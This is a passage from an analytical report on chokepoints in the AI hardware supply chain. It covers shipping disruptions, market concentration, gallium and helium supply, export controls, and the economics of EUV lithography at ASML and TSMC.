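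Scarcity made shipping carriers highly profitable even though customers could choose among them. The Federal Maritime Commission concluded that the trans-Pacific market was not concentrated and that competition was vigorous. Some customers and governments disagreed. South Korea's competition authority brought cases against dozens of shipping companies, and European trade groups called for a review of the carriers' exemption from parts of EU competition law. The commission was in effect judging a market it was responsible for policing, but rates later fell when demand did, which fits its conclusion. High prices had also attracted smaller regional operators, and services outside the three big carrier alliances reached around 30 per cent of capacity between Asia and the US West Coast. A newcomer can't enter advanced chipmaking by redeploying a few machines, so a supplier with little competition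 there could keep its gains for longer.

Carriers served buyers with little volume or bargaining power last. UNCTAD warned in 2021 that smaller shippers were at a disadvantage in booking space, while large retailers, including Walmart, Home Depot and Ikea, chartered their own ships. Long-term contracts also gave some protection. Average contract rates from Asia to North America rose by 47 per cent between July 2019 and July 2021, while the price of a single booking from Shanghai to New York rose about fivefold between September 2019 and September 2021. UNCTAD estimated that the surge in freight rates, if it lasted, would raise import prices by 24 per cent in small island states and 11 per cent worldwide. Carmakers had been in a similarly weak position with TSMC.

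The 2021 shipping disruptions are least useful as a guide to chip supply where intent matters. The Suez closure was an accident, and the canal authority, shipowners and cargo owners all wanted the route reopened. Nobody had closed the California ports. US restrictions on chip sales to China are deliberate, and a government that restricts sales on purpose can also try to block workarounds.

Some disruptions since then have been deliberate. In 2024, attacks on ships in the Red Sea forced many vessels to reroute. Together with drought at the Panama Canal, the attacks pushed the congestion index above 32 per cent, still well below its 2021 peak. Carriers could again sail around Africa, but ships leaving the Gulf have no alternative to the Strait of Hormuz, where disruption in 2026 also affected supplies for chipmakers.

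A deliberate closure may also have no announced end. Devetak and colleagues simulated a simultaneous 50-day closure of the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal and the Strait of Malacca. The world lost the equivalent of 4.62 normal days of arrivals when ships did not know the reopening date, and 3.78 days when they knew it from the start, because fewer ships waited or detoured needlessly. A chip buyer facing export controls has no known end date, which gives it a reason to start building an alternative supply immediately, even if that takes years.

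## What makes a step in a supply chain a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that one party can close to others, who cannot replace or bypass it soon enough. It differs from a bottleneck and from a concentrated step, though people often use the word for anything scarce or dominated by a few firms. A bottleneck limits the output of the whole chain at a given time, whoever owns it. A step is concentrated when few firms or countries carry it out, whether or not they use that position.

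A step can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were a bottleneck in 2021, but nobody was keeping particular importers out. Chip-design software never runs short, because suppliers can copy it without limit, but a government with authority over those suppliers could quickly cut off a chip designer's access.

### Four tests

A step is a chokepoint if it passes all of these tests:

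1. Few suppliers carry it out.
2. Buyers have no ready substitute for what it provides.
3. Setting up a new source takes a long time.
4. Some party has the legal or physical power to close it.

How long a buyer can wait for a new source depends partly on its stocks. After a complete cut-off, if the stock covers S months of normal use and a new source takes R months to arrange, production stops for R − S months, or not at all if S is at least R. If a fraction f of normal deliveries still arrives, the stock lasts S/(1 − f) months, so six months' stock lasts a year when half the deliveries continue.

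The party in the fourth test may be a company that refuses a customer, a government that denies an export licence, or an armed force that blocks a shipping lane. Governments can close steps that no single company could. If ten competing firms make a product in the same country, a foreign buyer can easily switch between them, but has no supplier left if that country bans exports. When the party is a government, the first test should therefore count countries rather than suppliers.

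### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², with shares in per cent

Three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single supplier gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index rises when a large firm takes market share from a smaller one, even if the number of firms stays the same. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would have the same index, which is about 2.6 for the three suppliers above. US competition agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

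Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain of inputs behind AI, with figures as of July 2026. The last column here converts each result into the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
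| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Competition authorities have mostly studied AI models, the least concentrated layer. Akimitsu argues that they could do little about the most concentrated layers anyway, because a merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or regulate a foreign refinery.

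The figures vary in quality. Those for model use come from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. The cloud figures measure revenue, which only roughly tracks computing capacity, and the figures for memory and packaging are market researchers' estimates. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the sources lump together, so the results are minimums. This makes little difference for packaging, where the index of 8,100 is TSMC's 90 per cent share squared. A single rival with the remaining 10 per cent would raise it only to 8,200.

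A larger problem is that the table counts countries for gallium and firms for everything else, a choice that can greatly change the result. Chip-design software scores only 2,030 by firm, but it would score at least 9,216 by country if the American share were 96 per cent, the older figure that Lin gives. The developers of frontier models score about 490 by organisation in 2025 but 5,539 by country in the first seven months of 2026, because most of them are American or Chinese. The country scores are the relevant ones for a government that wants to deny something to another country.

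Economists have also warned against inferring power from concentration alone. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argues that a firm may have a large market share because it is more efficient, and may still be unable to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Measured concentration also depends on how researchers define the market. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally over the same years.

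Akimitsu replies that each layer in the study is a single production step with few or no substitutes, so a high index reflects a real constraint. That is convincing for EUV machines, which have no rival, but the index cannot establish it. Whether a step is a chokepoint depends on what buyers could do if a supplier stopped selling, and market shares from a period when every supplier was willing to sell do not measure that.

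Wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a factory, show the difference. Lin puts Japan's share of that market at 88 per cent, which gives an index of at least 7,744, almost as high as for advanced packaging. But the technology is fairly simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. If Japan cut off supply, other producers could expand, and Japan would probably lose customers.

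### Why a cheap input can still stop production

A dominant supplier can raise its price or withhold its product. Which threat is more serious depends on how much of the buyer's total cost the input accounts for. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of the input and x the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of cost is then θ = px/C. If x stays the same:

percentage rise in product cost = θ × percentage rise in input price

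If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip and its price triples, a rise of 200 per cent, the chip costs 0.2 per cent more to make. If the input made up 40 per cent of the cost, the same price rise would add 80 per cent. Akimitsu states the rule as an elasticity, which is exact for small changes. For large changes it gives an upper limit, because buyers may find ways to use less of the input.

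The rule does not cover a complete loss of supply. A factory that cannot get an essential gas makes no chips, even if the gas would have cost only a few cents per chip. A higher price for such a cheap input would hardly affect production, so a government that wants leverage over chipmakers would gain little from taxing its export and much more from banning it.

A small cost share also helps the buyer. In a partial shortage, chipmakers can outbid users for whom the same input is a major expense. They can also afford to stockpile it, since a year's supply of an input worth 0.1 per cent of annual costs ties up only that amount, plus the cost of storage. Both defences fail if nobody will sell, or if the input does not keep.

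### The power to deny and the power to observe

Political scientists have asked when a state can use such a position against others. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks tend to form around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs to save money. Newcomers join the largest hub, and its operators learn from handling the most business, so its lead grows. A state with authority over a hub can then use it for purposes its builders never intended.

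Their main example is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks set up in 1973 to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needs European cooperation to make full use of it as a chokepoint.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power over a hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the hub or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect is the power to learn what others are doing from the traffic passing through it. The second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer could watch everyone inside.

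A state can have the power to monitor a hub's users or the power to exclude them without having both. To use either power, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it act. Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States and its allies could both monitor bank messages and exclude countries from SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. In chipmaking, a foundry knows which customers ordered which designs and how many. A government with authority over the foundry could therefore learn who was building up compute without blocking any sales.

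Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network brings. On that definition, a party in such a position may never need to cut off supply, since a credible threat to do so can be enough.

Farrell and Newman argued against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several competing hubs and to become less unequal over time. The disagreement is partly about timescale, since Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term and accept that networks may change in the longer term. They describe how Germany tried to develop wireless technology to escape Britain's near monopoly of international communications before the First World War. Their detailed evidence comes from finance and the internet. They mention supply chains only as a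 likely further case and exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, so whether their argument applies to a particular factory or mineral has to be tested case by case.

### Gallium

Gallium has the highest index of any mineral in Akimitsu's study. China produced about 99 per cent of the world's 909 tonnes of primary low-purity gallium in 2025. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China then rose sharply. Gallium therefore passes the first and fourth tests easily. Manufacturers use it mainly in radio chips, lasers and power electronics, where it has no close substitute. Accelerator dies are made of silicon, so a gallium embargo would affect the equipment around the dies more than the dies.

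It is less clear whether gallium meets the third test. Gallium has no ore of its own, but bauxite contains traces of it, which refiners can recover while turning the bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

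A new source would therefore need extra equipment at existing plants but no new mine, so geology does not give China lasting control of the supply. One assessment that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced. Companies have announced projects in at least six countries since 2023. Gallium is still a chokepoint for now, because these projects take time to finance and build, and China could undercut them on price once they opened.

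### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

The helium shortage has been a more severe test for chipmakers, who use the gas to cool wafers and EUV machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers. The president of Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota told CBS News that 40 to 50 per cent of the factory's machines use helium and that it would have to shut down without the gas (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). A physicist estimated in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might do some of the cooling, but at perhaps 10,000 times the price.

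Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, and shipped nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait to what it called hostile shipping when war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Iranian strikes also damaged Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produces its helium. The market lost a third of world supply within days.

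East Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed to a loss of Qatari helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. South Korea got about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar. In March, Tom's Hardware expected chip factories to feel the loss within weeks, and Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) warned that Taiwan would struggle to meet its needs for helium and natural gas if the war dragged on.

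The worst of this had not happened by November. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar was getting less from one of its three suppliers but was still running. Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* reported in June that the crisis had further strained hardware supply, but gave no figure for lost output.

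At first, chipmakers could draw on stocks of helium. South Korea's government said in April that its chipmakers had several months' worth, and Samsung and SK Hynix began recycling some of their helium, according to Lidovky.cz's *Konflikt na Blízkém východě komplikuje dodávky pro čipový průmysl*. TSMC said it had been buying from several regions before the war. Supplies from elsewhere then filled part of the gap. American helium exports rose by 70 per cent, and by July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

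The cost-share rule helps to explain why chipmakers did better than others. Spot prices for helium tripled, but that matters little to a company whose chips are worth far more than the helium used to make them. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, or roughly 38 million cubic metres, and about 127 million cubic metres remained without Qatar's supply. By contrast, a laboratory at the University of Chicago was offered only half of the previous year's amount by its supplier, and its staff had to consider which research magnets to give up.

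Chipmakers have fewer alternative suppliers than those totals suggest. A former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide told CBS News that chipmakers in Korea, Taiwan and Singapore traditionally had only two qualified sources, Qatar and Exxon in the United States. Most American helium comes from a single site in Wyoming. Chipmakers have thus replaced much of their dependence on Qatar with dependence on a site under American jurisdiction. Helium is also hard to stockpile because liquid helium boils away, although suppliers can keep the gas in underground salt caverns.

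Other materials have followed a similar course. The war has reduced supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make plastics and solvents. *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) found higher costs in July but no direct shortage of chips. South Korea's central bank said the country had enough bromine for several months.

The strait meets all four tests for ships leaving the Gulf, although Iran only partly controls it. Iran demands transit permits and continues to target ships that cross without one, while the US Navy escorts others along the southern side. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 American-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with an average of 138 ships a day in 2025. On 5 December, International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Status Today* still described commercial shipping as near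 a standstill.

Helium has so far not been a chokepoint for chipmakers, because the party that closed the strait controls only a third of supply and buyers found enough elsewhere. That could change if the American source also failed. Reopening the strait would not restore all of Qatar's output at once. Qatar estimated the damage at 14 per cent of its annual helium exports and said repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

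### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

Iran was not targeting chipmakers, but Japan came much closer to doing so in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Exporters needed a separate licence for each shipment, and officials could take about 90 days to decide. Japan cited concerns about how South Korea handled sensitive goods, but South Korea saw the controls as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

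Japanese firms dominated all three markets, and Samsung and SK Hynix could not make chips without the first two materials. Both companies nevertheless kept their factories running. They drew on stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Korean firms such as Soulbrain expanded production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Samsung reportedly obtained photoresist from Belgium, where the Japanese manufacturer JSR had a joint venture that was not subject to Japan's licensing. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, as its relations with South Korea improved.

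Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace than its market shares had suggested. The case is weaker evidence about photoresist for EUV machines, for which Korean chipmakers continued to rely on Japanese companies. Japan began approving some shipments within weeks, so South Korea never faced a full embargo. A complete and lasting ban would have been a harder test, but Japanese chemical companies would also have lost some of their largest customers.

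### Electricity for data centres

Data centres have no substitute for electricity, and new supply can take years to arrange. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent.

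Electricity can be a severe bottleneck, but no single party controls the supply. If a utility or local authority refuses one site, the developer can try another region, another country or its own generators. Nobody can deny a particular AI company electricity everywhere, whereas the Dutch government could deny new EUV machines to an AI company that wanted to build a fab.

Electricity may be a chokepoint for a fab that already exists, because its owner cannot move it. Even before the war, TSMC's chief executive named electricity in Taiwan as a chief worry, according to Lidovky.cz. The island imports more than 90 per cent of its energy, and nearly 40 per cent of its liquefied natural gas came from the Middle East in 2025. A country that can block a strait can therefore threaten the power supply of the factories that make most AI accelerators, even though no one controls the world's electricity.

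## Lithography machines and leading-edge chip fabrication

TSMC's factories in Taiwan print the finest layers of accelerator dies with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. TSMC's only competitors at the leading edge, Samsung and Intel, use the same machines but make few of the leading accelerators.

### How fine a pattern light can print

A lithography machine normally shrinks the photomask's pattern to a quarter of its original size on the wafer. Light spreads out as it passes through narrow gaps, so the image of a very fine pattern blurs. A short formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

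half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line in a row of equal lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the design of the mask and the angle of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and good production processes come close to that limit.

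| Machine | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.30 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7 nm |

Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, which allows a numerical aperture above 1. By the time chipmakers needed lines much finer than 40 nm, they could gain little more from k₁ or the aperture, and the remaining option was a much shorter wavelength. The finest wiring in a 3 nm chip has a half-pitch of roughly 12 nm, about the limit of a standard EUV machine.

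### Printing finer lines with repeated exposures

DUV machines can still make patterns finer than 40 nm, because the limit applies to the spacing of lines printed in a single exposure. A chipmaker can print every second line, then etch those lines into the wafer, making them thinner in the process. It then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines. Two exposures with a 40 nm limit can produce lines and gaps of 20 nm.

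The second pattern must land exactly between the lines of the first. If it is 3 nm off, one gap shrinks to 17 nm and the next grows to 23 nm. A different method avoids this problem by using a single exposure to print temporary lines. A deposition tool covers them with a thin film, and an etching tool removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Another step then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls where each line was. Doing this twice gives four walls per line and a half-pitch of 10 nm. But the result is always a regular set of stripes, so the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

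Extra exposures take up machine time. ASML plans a DUV machine that can expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If a layer needs three exposures, the machine would finish 110 layers an hour, compared with 230 for ASML's current EUV model. The steps between exposures often take longer than the exposures themselves, because the wafer returns each time to the coating, etching, cleaning and inspection tools, and in a nearly full fab it waits in a queue at each one.

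Yield also falls. If each extra pass ruined 0.5 per cent of the dies, thirty extra passes would leave 86 per cent (0.995³⁰) of the dies that would otherwise have worked. Real losses vary with the process, but they compound in the same way.

Despite these costs, chipmakers reached 7 nm with DUV alone. TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV, and TSMC used it to make Nvidia's A100, the chip on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Chinese fabs, which cannot buy EUV machines, now make 7 nm chips with ASML's DUV machines.

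In a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed whether 7 nm chips could also make up for a shortage of EUV machines elsewhere. The interviewer noted that Nvidia's B100, a much newer chip than the A100, performs only about three times as many operations a second in the same number format. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could apply to a 7 nm chip.

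Patel replied that the comparison leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. Large models run on hundreds of chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Finer manufacturing lets each chip do more of the work, which reduces the slower transfers between chips. In one comparison of running trained models, Nvidia's Blackwell generation was about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper.

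That example partly supports the interviewer's point, since Patel also said that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. The gain therefore came from design and networking, some of which would carry over to 7 nm. Patel agreed that companies might turn to 7 nm if they were short enough of compute to accept the higher cost and power use. 7 nm is an expensive fallback for developers that can buy the newest chips, but developers that can't buy them may still train large models on 7 nm chips.

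### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator releases about 50,000 tiny droplets a second, and a laser hits each one as it falls. According to Patel, the first two of three pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off light at 13.5 nm.

Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV machines must direct it through a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, only about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) remains. A brighter source allows shorter exposures, and Patel expects source power to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts.

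The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions. Patel puts their accelerations at around nine times gravity. As the stages pass, the light scans the pattern onto an area of 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts and the scan repeats, dozens of times per wafer. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nm, so the error in each moving part must be smaller than that.

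The scanned area also limits a die to about 8.6 cm², and the largest accelerator dies come close to that. High-NA machines, ASML's newest type, print finer lines but cover only half the area at a time. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calls this a drawback for large dies, because a designer would have to join two exposures or divide the die. Larger masks could restore the full area. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030 and to move to 12-inch masks in 2031, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call.

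### Why ASML has no rival

ASML had EUV working in some form by the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought stakes in the company and helped pay for its research. Nikon and Canon, ASML's two rivals in older kinds of lithography, also worked on EUV but gave up before they had a machine to sell.

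A new competitor would need to match ASML's suppliers as well as its designs. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, using laser amplifiers from Trumpf. The stage that holds the mask comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Only Carl Zeiss makes the optics, and ASML owns just under a quarter of the Zeiss business that makes them. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 60 machines a year takes little more than a thousand mirrors. That is closer to craft work than to mass production, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it.

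ASML spends many months building and testing each machine in the Netherlands, taking it apart, flying the pieces to the customer, and reassembling and testing it there. Even with enough money, a competitor would have to find suppliers and train specialists before it could start improving its own machine's reliability. It would also be entering a market of fewer than a hundred machines a year, in which ASML already supplies every customer.

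ASML is itself vulnerable because it depends on its suppliers. It cannot ship more machines than Zeiss can equip with optics, and a fire at one supplier could delay the whole industry. The Netherlands, Germany and the United States each have jurisdiction over essential parts of the machines.

### Output, price and orders

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026. It intends to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is considering a further increase of 30 per cent or more in 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML received €4.1 billion for 17 EUV machines, an average of €241 million each.

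ASML expects demand to exceed its output in both 2027 and 2028. It is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. Some of these customers may be requesting more machines than they need because they fear rationing. But ASML's customers say they have long-term commitments from their own buyers, which makes a wave of cancellations less likely than it was for memory chips in the 1980s.

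The planned increase shows that output can grow faster than it seemed a few months earlier. In March, Patel expected ASML to reach a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now plans to reach that rate by 2028.

Patel also called ASML generous because it had never raised prices by more than its machines had improved. ASML has since finished negotiating what it calls value-based pricing with its main customers, and the effect will begin to show in 2027 and reach full size in 2028. Customers have little choice about paying, but an EUV machine costs little compared with the chips it helps make.

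### How many machines a gigawatt needs

AI companies often measure their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power. A rack of 72 GPUs draws a little over 100 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can run at most about 720,000 GPUs. Patel estimated how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, starting from the wafers required: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.

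A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. The 3 nm wafers alone therefore need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer. With the 5 nm and memory wafers, the total comes to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

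Patel rounds this to three and a half machines working for a year. The machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, while the data centre costs about $50 billion.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed machine speed. At ASML's rated 230 wafers an hour and the same running time, one machine would make 1.8 million exposures a year, and a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. Fabs often use more light per exposure than the rating assumes to get sharper patterns, which slows the machine, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. More efficient chips would also change the result.

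Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. But by the same estimates, about 700 machines would be in use by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of new chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. EUV would become the bottleneck only if several developers wanted as much compute as OpenAI, or if a large share of the machines were still making phone chips, computer chips and ordinary memory.

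A refusal to sell EUV machines would take effect slowly, because TSMC and other chipmakers already had an estimated 250 to 300 of them in March 2026, and these can work for many years. A chipmaker that could buy no more would keep its present output but be unable to grow, whereas a chip designer that lost access to its foundry would run out of new chips within months.

### Other tools and maintenance

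Patel estimates that lithography accounts for about 30 per cent of the cost of making an advanced logic chip. Dozens of other steps separate one EUV layer from the next. Etching tools have to cut trenches far deeper than they are wide without damaging the walls. Some deposition tools build a film one layer of atoms at a time by letting in one gas, pumping it out and letting in another. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, is a leading maker of these tools.

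Inspection tools detect defects too small to see with an ordinary microscope, so engineers can correct a fault before it affects thousands of wafers. KLA, an American company, has more than half of this market. Japan's Lasertec makes machines that use EUV light to check EUV masks. Most other kinds of tool have at least two suppliers, so no single company can cut off chipmakers' access to them, but nearly all the advanced ones come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

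A fab still depends on toolmakers after the sale, because tin dirties the mirror nearest the light source in an EUV machine, parts wear out, and software needs updates. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 28 per cent of its revenue. If an EUV machine that normally runs 90 per cent of the time drops to 60 per cent, it loses a third of its output. A toolmaker that withdrew its engineers and spare parts could gradually reduce the output of a fab that already owned its machines. Upgrades can raise a fab's output sooner than new machines can.

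### Why defects matter so much for accelerators

Owning the right tools does not make a chipmaker competitive. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer, and that a single one ruins a die. If A is the area of the die and D the average number of defects per square centimetre, a die has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

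At 0.1 defects per cm², an accelerator die of 8 cm² has a yield of e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent, while a phone chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 90 per cent. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore still waste more than half of the accelerator dies.

Halving the defects to 0.05 per cm² raises the yield of the large die to 67 per cent, so the same wafers produce 50 per cent more working chips. Designers can get a similar gain by splitting the die into two of 4 cm² each. These smaller dies have a yield of 67 per cent at the original defect rate, and the packaging firm can test them and join only the good ones. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large dies in each package, though mainly to get past the limit on die size.

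Real yields are often better than the model predicts because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because designers include spare circuits so they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest of the chip. The model still shows why small differences between foundries have such a large effect on accelerators.

### Why production gathered at TSMC

More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s. Most dropped out as each new generation of factory cost more than the last. GlobalFoundries, once a serious rival to TSMC, gave up its 7 nm process in 2018.

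The cost of an idle fab helps explain this. Suppose a fab has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and can process 400,000 wafers a year, each holding about 60 large dies. At full capacity and a yield of 45 per cent, the fixed cost per working die is about $370. A challenger runs an identical fab at half capacity, and its process has twice as many defects, which lowers the yield to about 20 per cent. Its fixed cost per working die is about $1,650, more than four times as much.

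The challenger would need more customers to fill the fab and more wafers to learn where its defects come from, but customers will hesitate until yields improve. Phone makers gave TSMC that volume early by ordering small chips in enormous numbers, and each generation of phone chips gave its engineers practice before the larger AI dies arrived. High-performance computing, which includes AI, now brings in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. At the end of 2020, smartphones accounted for 51 per cent.

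Trust reinforces this lead, because a customer has to show the foundry its designs years before launch and count on it to deliver. Intel and Samsung, unlike TSMC, also compete with potential customers, Intel in processors and Samsung in phones and chips. In July 2026, when asked about competition from the two companies, TSMC chairman Wei said that choosing a foundry was unlike buying milk, where a dissatisfied shopper can go to the next store.

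TSMC has also limited its price increases. Wei told analysts that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and joked about envying a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin when TSMC's was 68 per cent. However, TSMC is reportedly considering raising advanced wafer prices by 5 to 10 per cent in 2027, with premiums that could raise some costs by 25 per cent for customers who want more than their original allocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

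*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at more than 78 per cent. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and Taiwan's government has an interest in presenting the island as indispensable. The 78 per cent figure includes older chips, and Taiwan's share is higher for leading accelerators.

### Capacity, investment and unmet demand

TSMC's 3 nm process brought in 33 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and its 5 nm process 28 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). The share from the 2 nm process, which is in its first year of volume production, rose from 3 to 8 per cent in one quarter. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 and its next process, A14, to enter volume production in 2028.

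TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and in October it kept its plan for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way around the world, compared with four or five at a time in the past.

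At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how many chipmaking tools it would need to buy to meet demand in 2026. The estimate had risen to 1.5 times the original by the end of March and 1.9 times by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). TSMC's planned investment for the year rose by only about 15 per cent over roughly the same period. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, because a tool ordered in 2026 may arrive, and require payment, a year or more later.

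In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it planned with toolmakers well in advance. But by September its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, was saying that toolmakers could not double their own capacity at once and that a shortage of construction workers was slowing new fabs in Taiwan and Arizona, UDN's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清* reports. Tools that used to arrive in three to six months now reportedly take up to eight. TSMC has stopped haggling over this year's orders and is paying the existing prices to get its tools on time.

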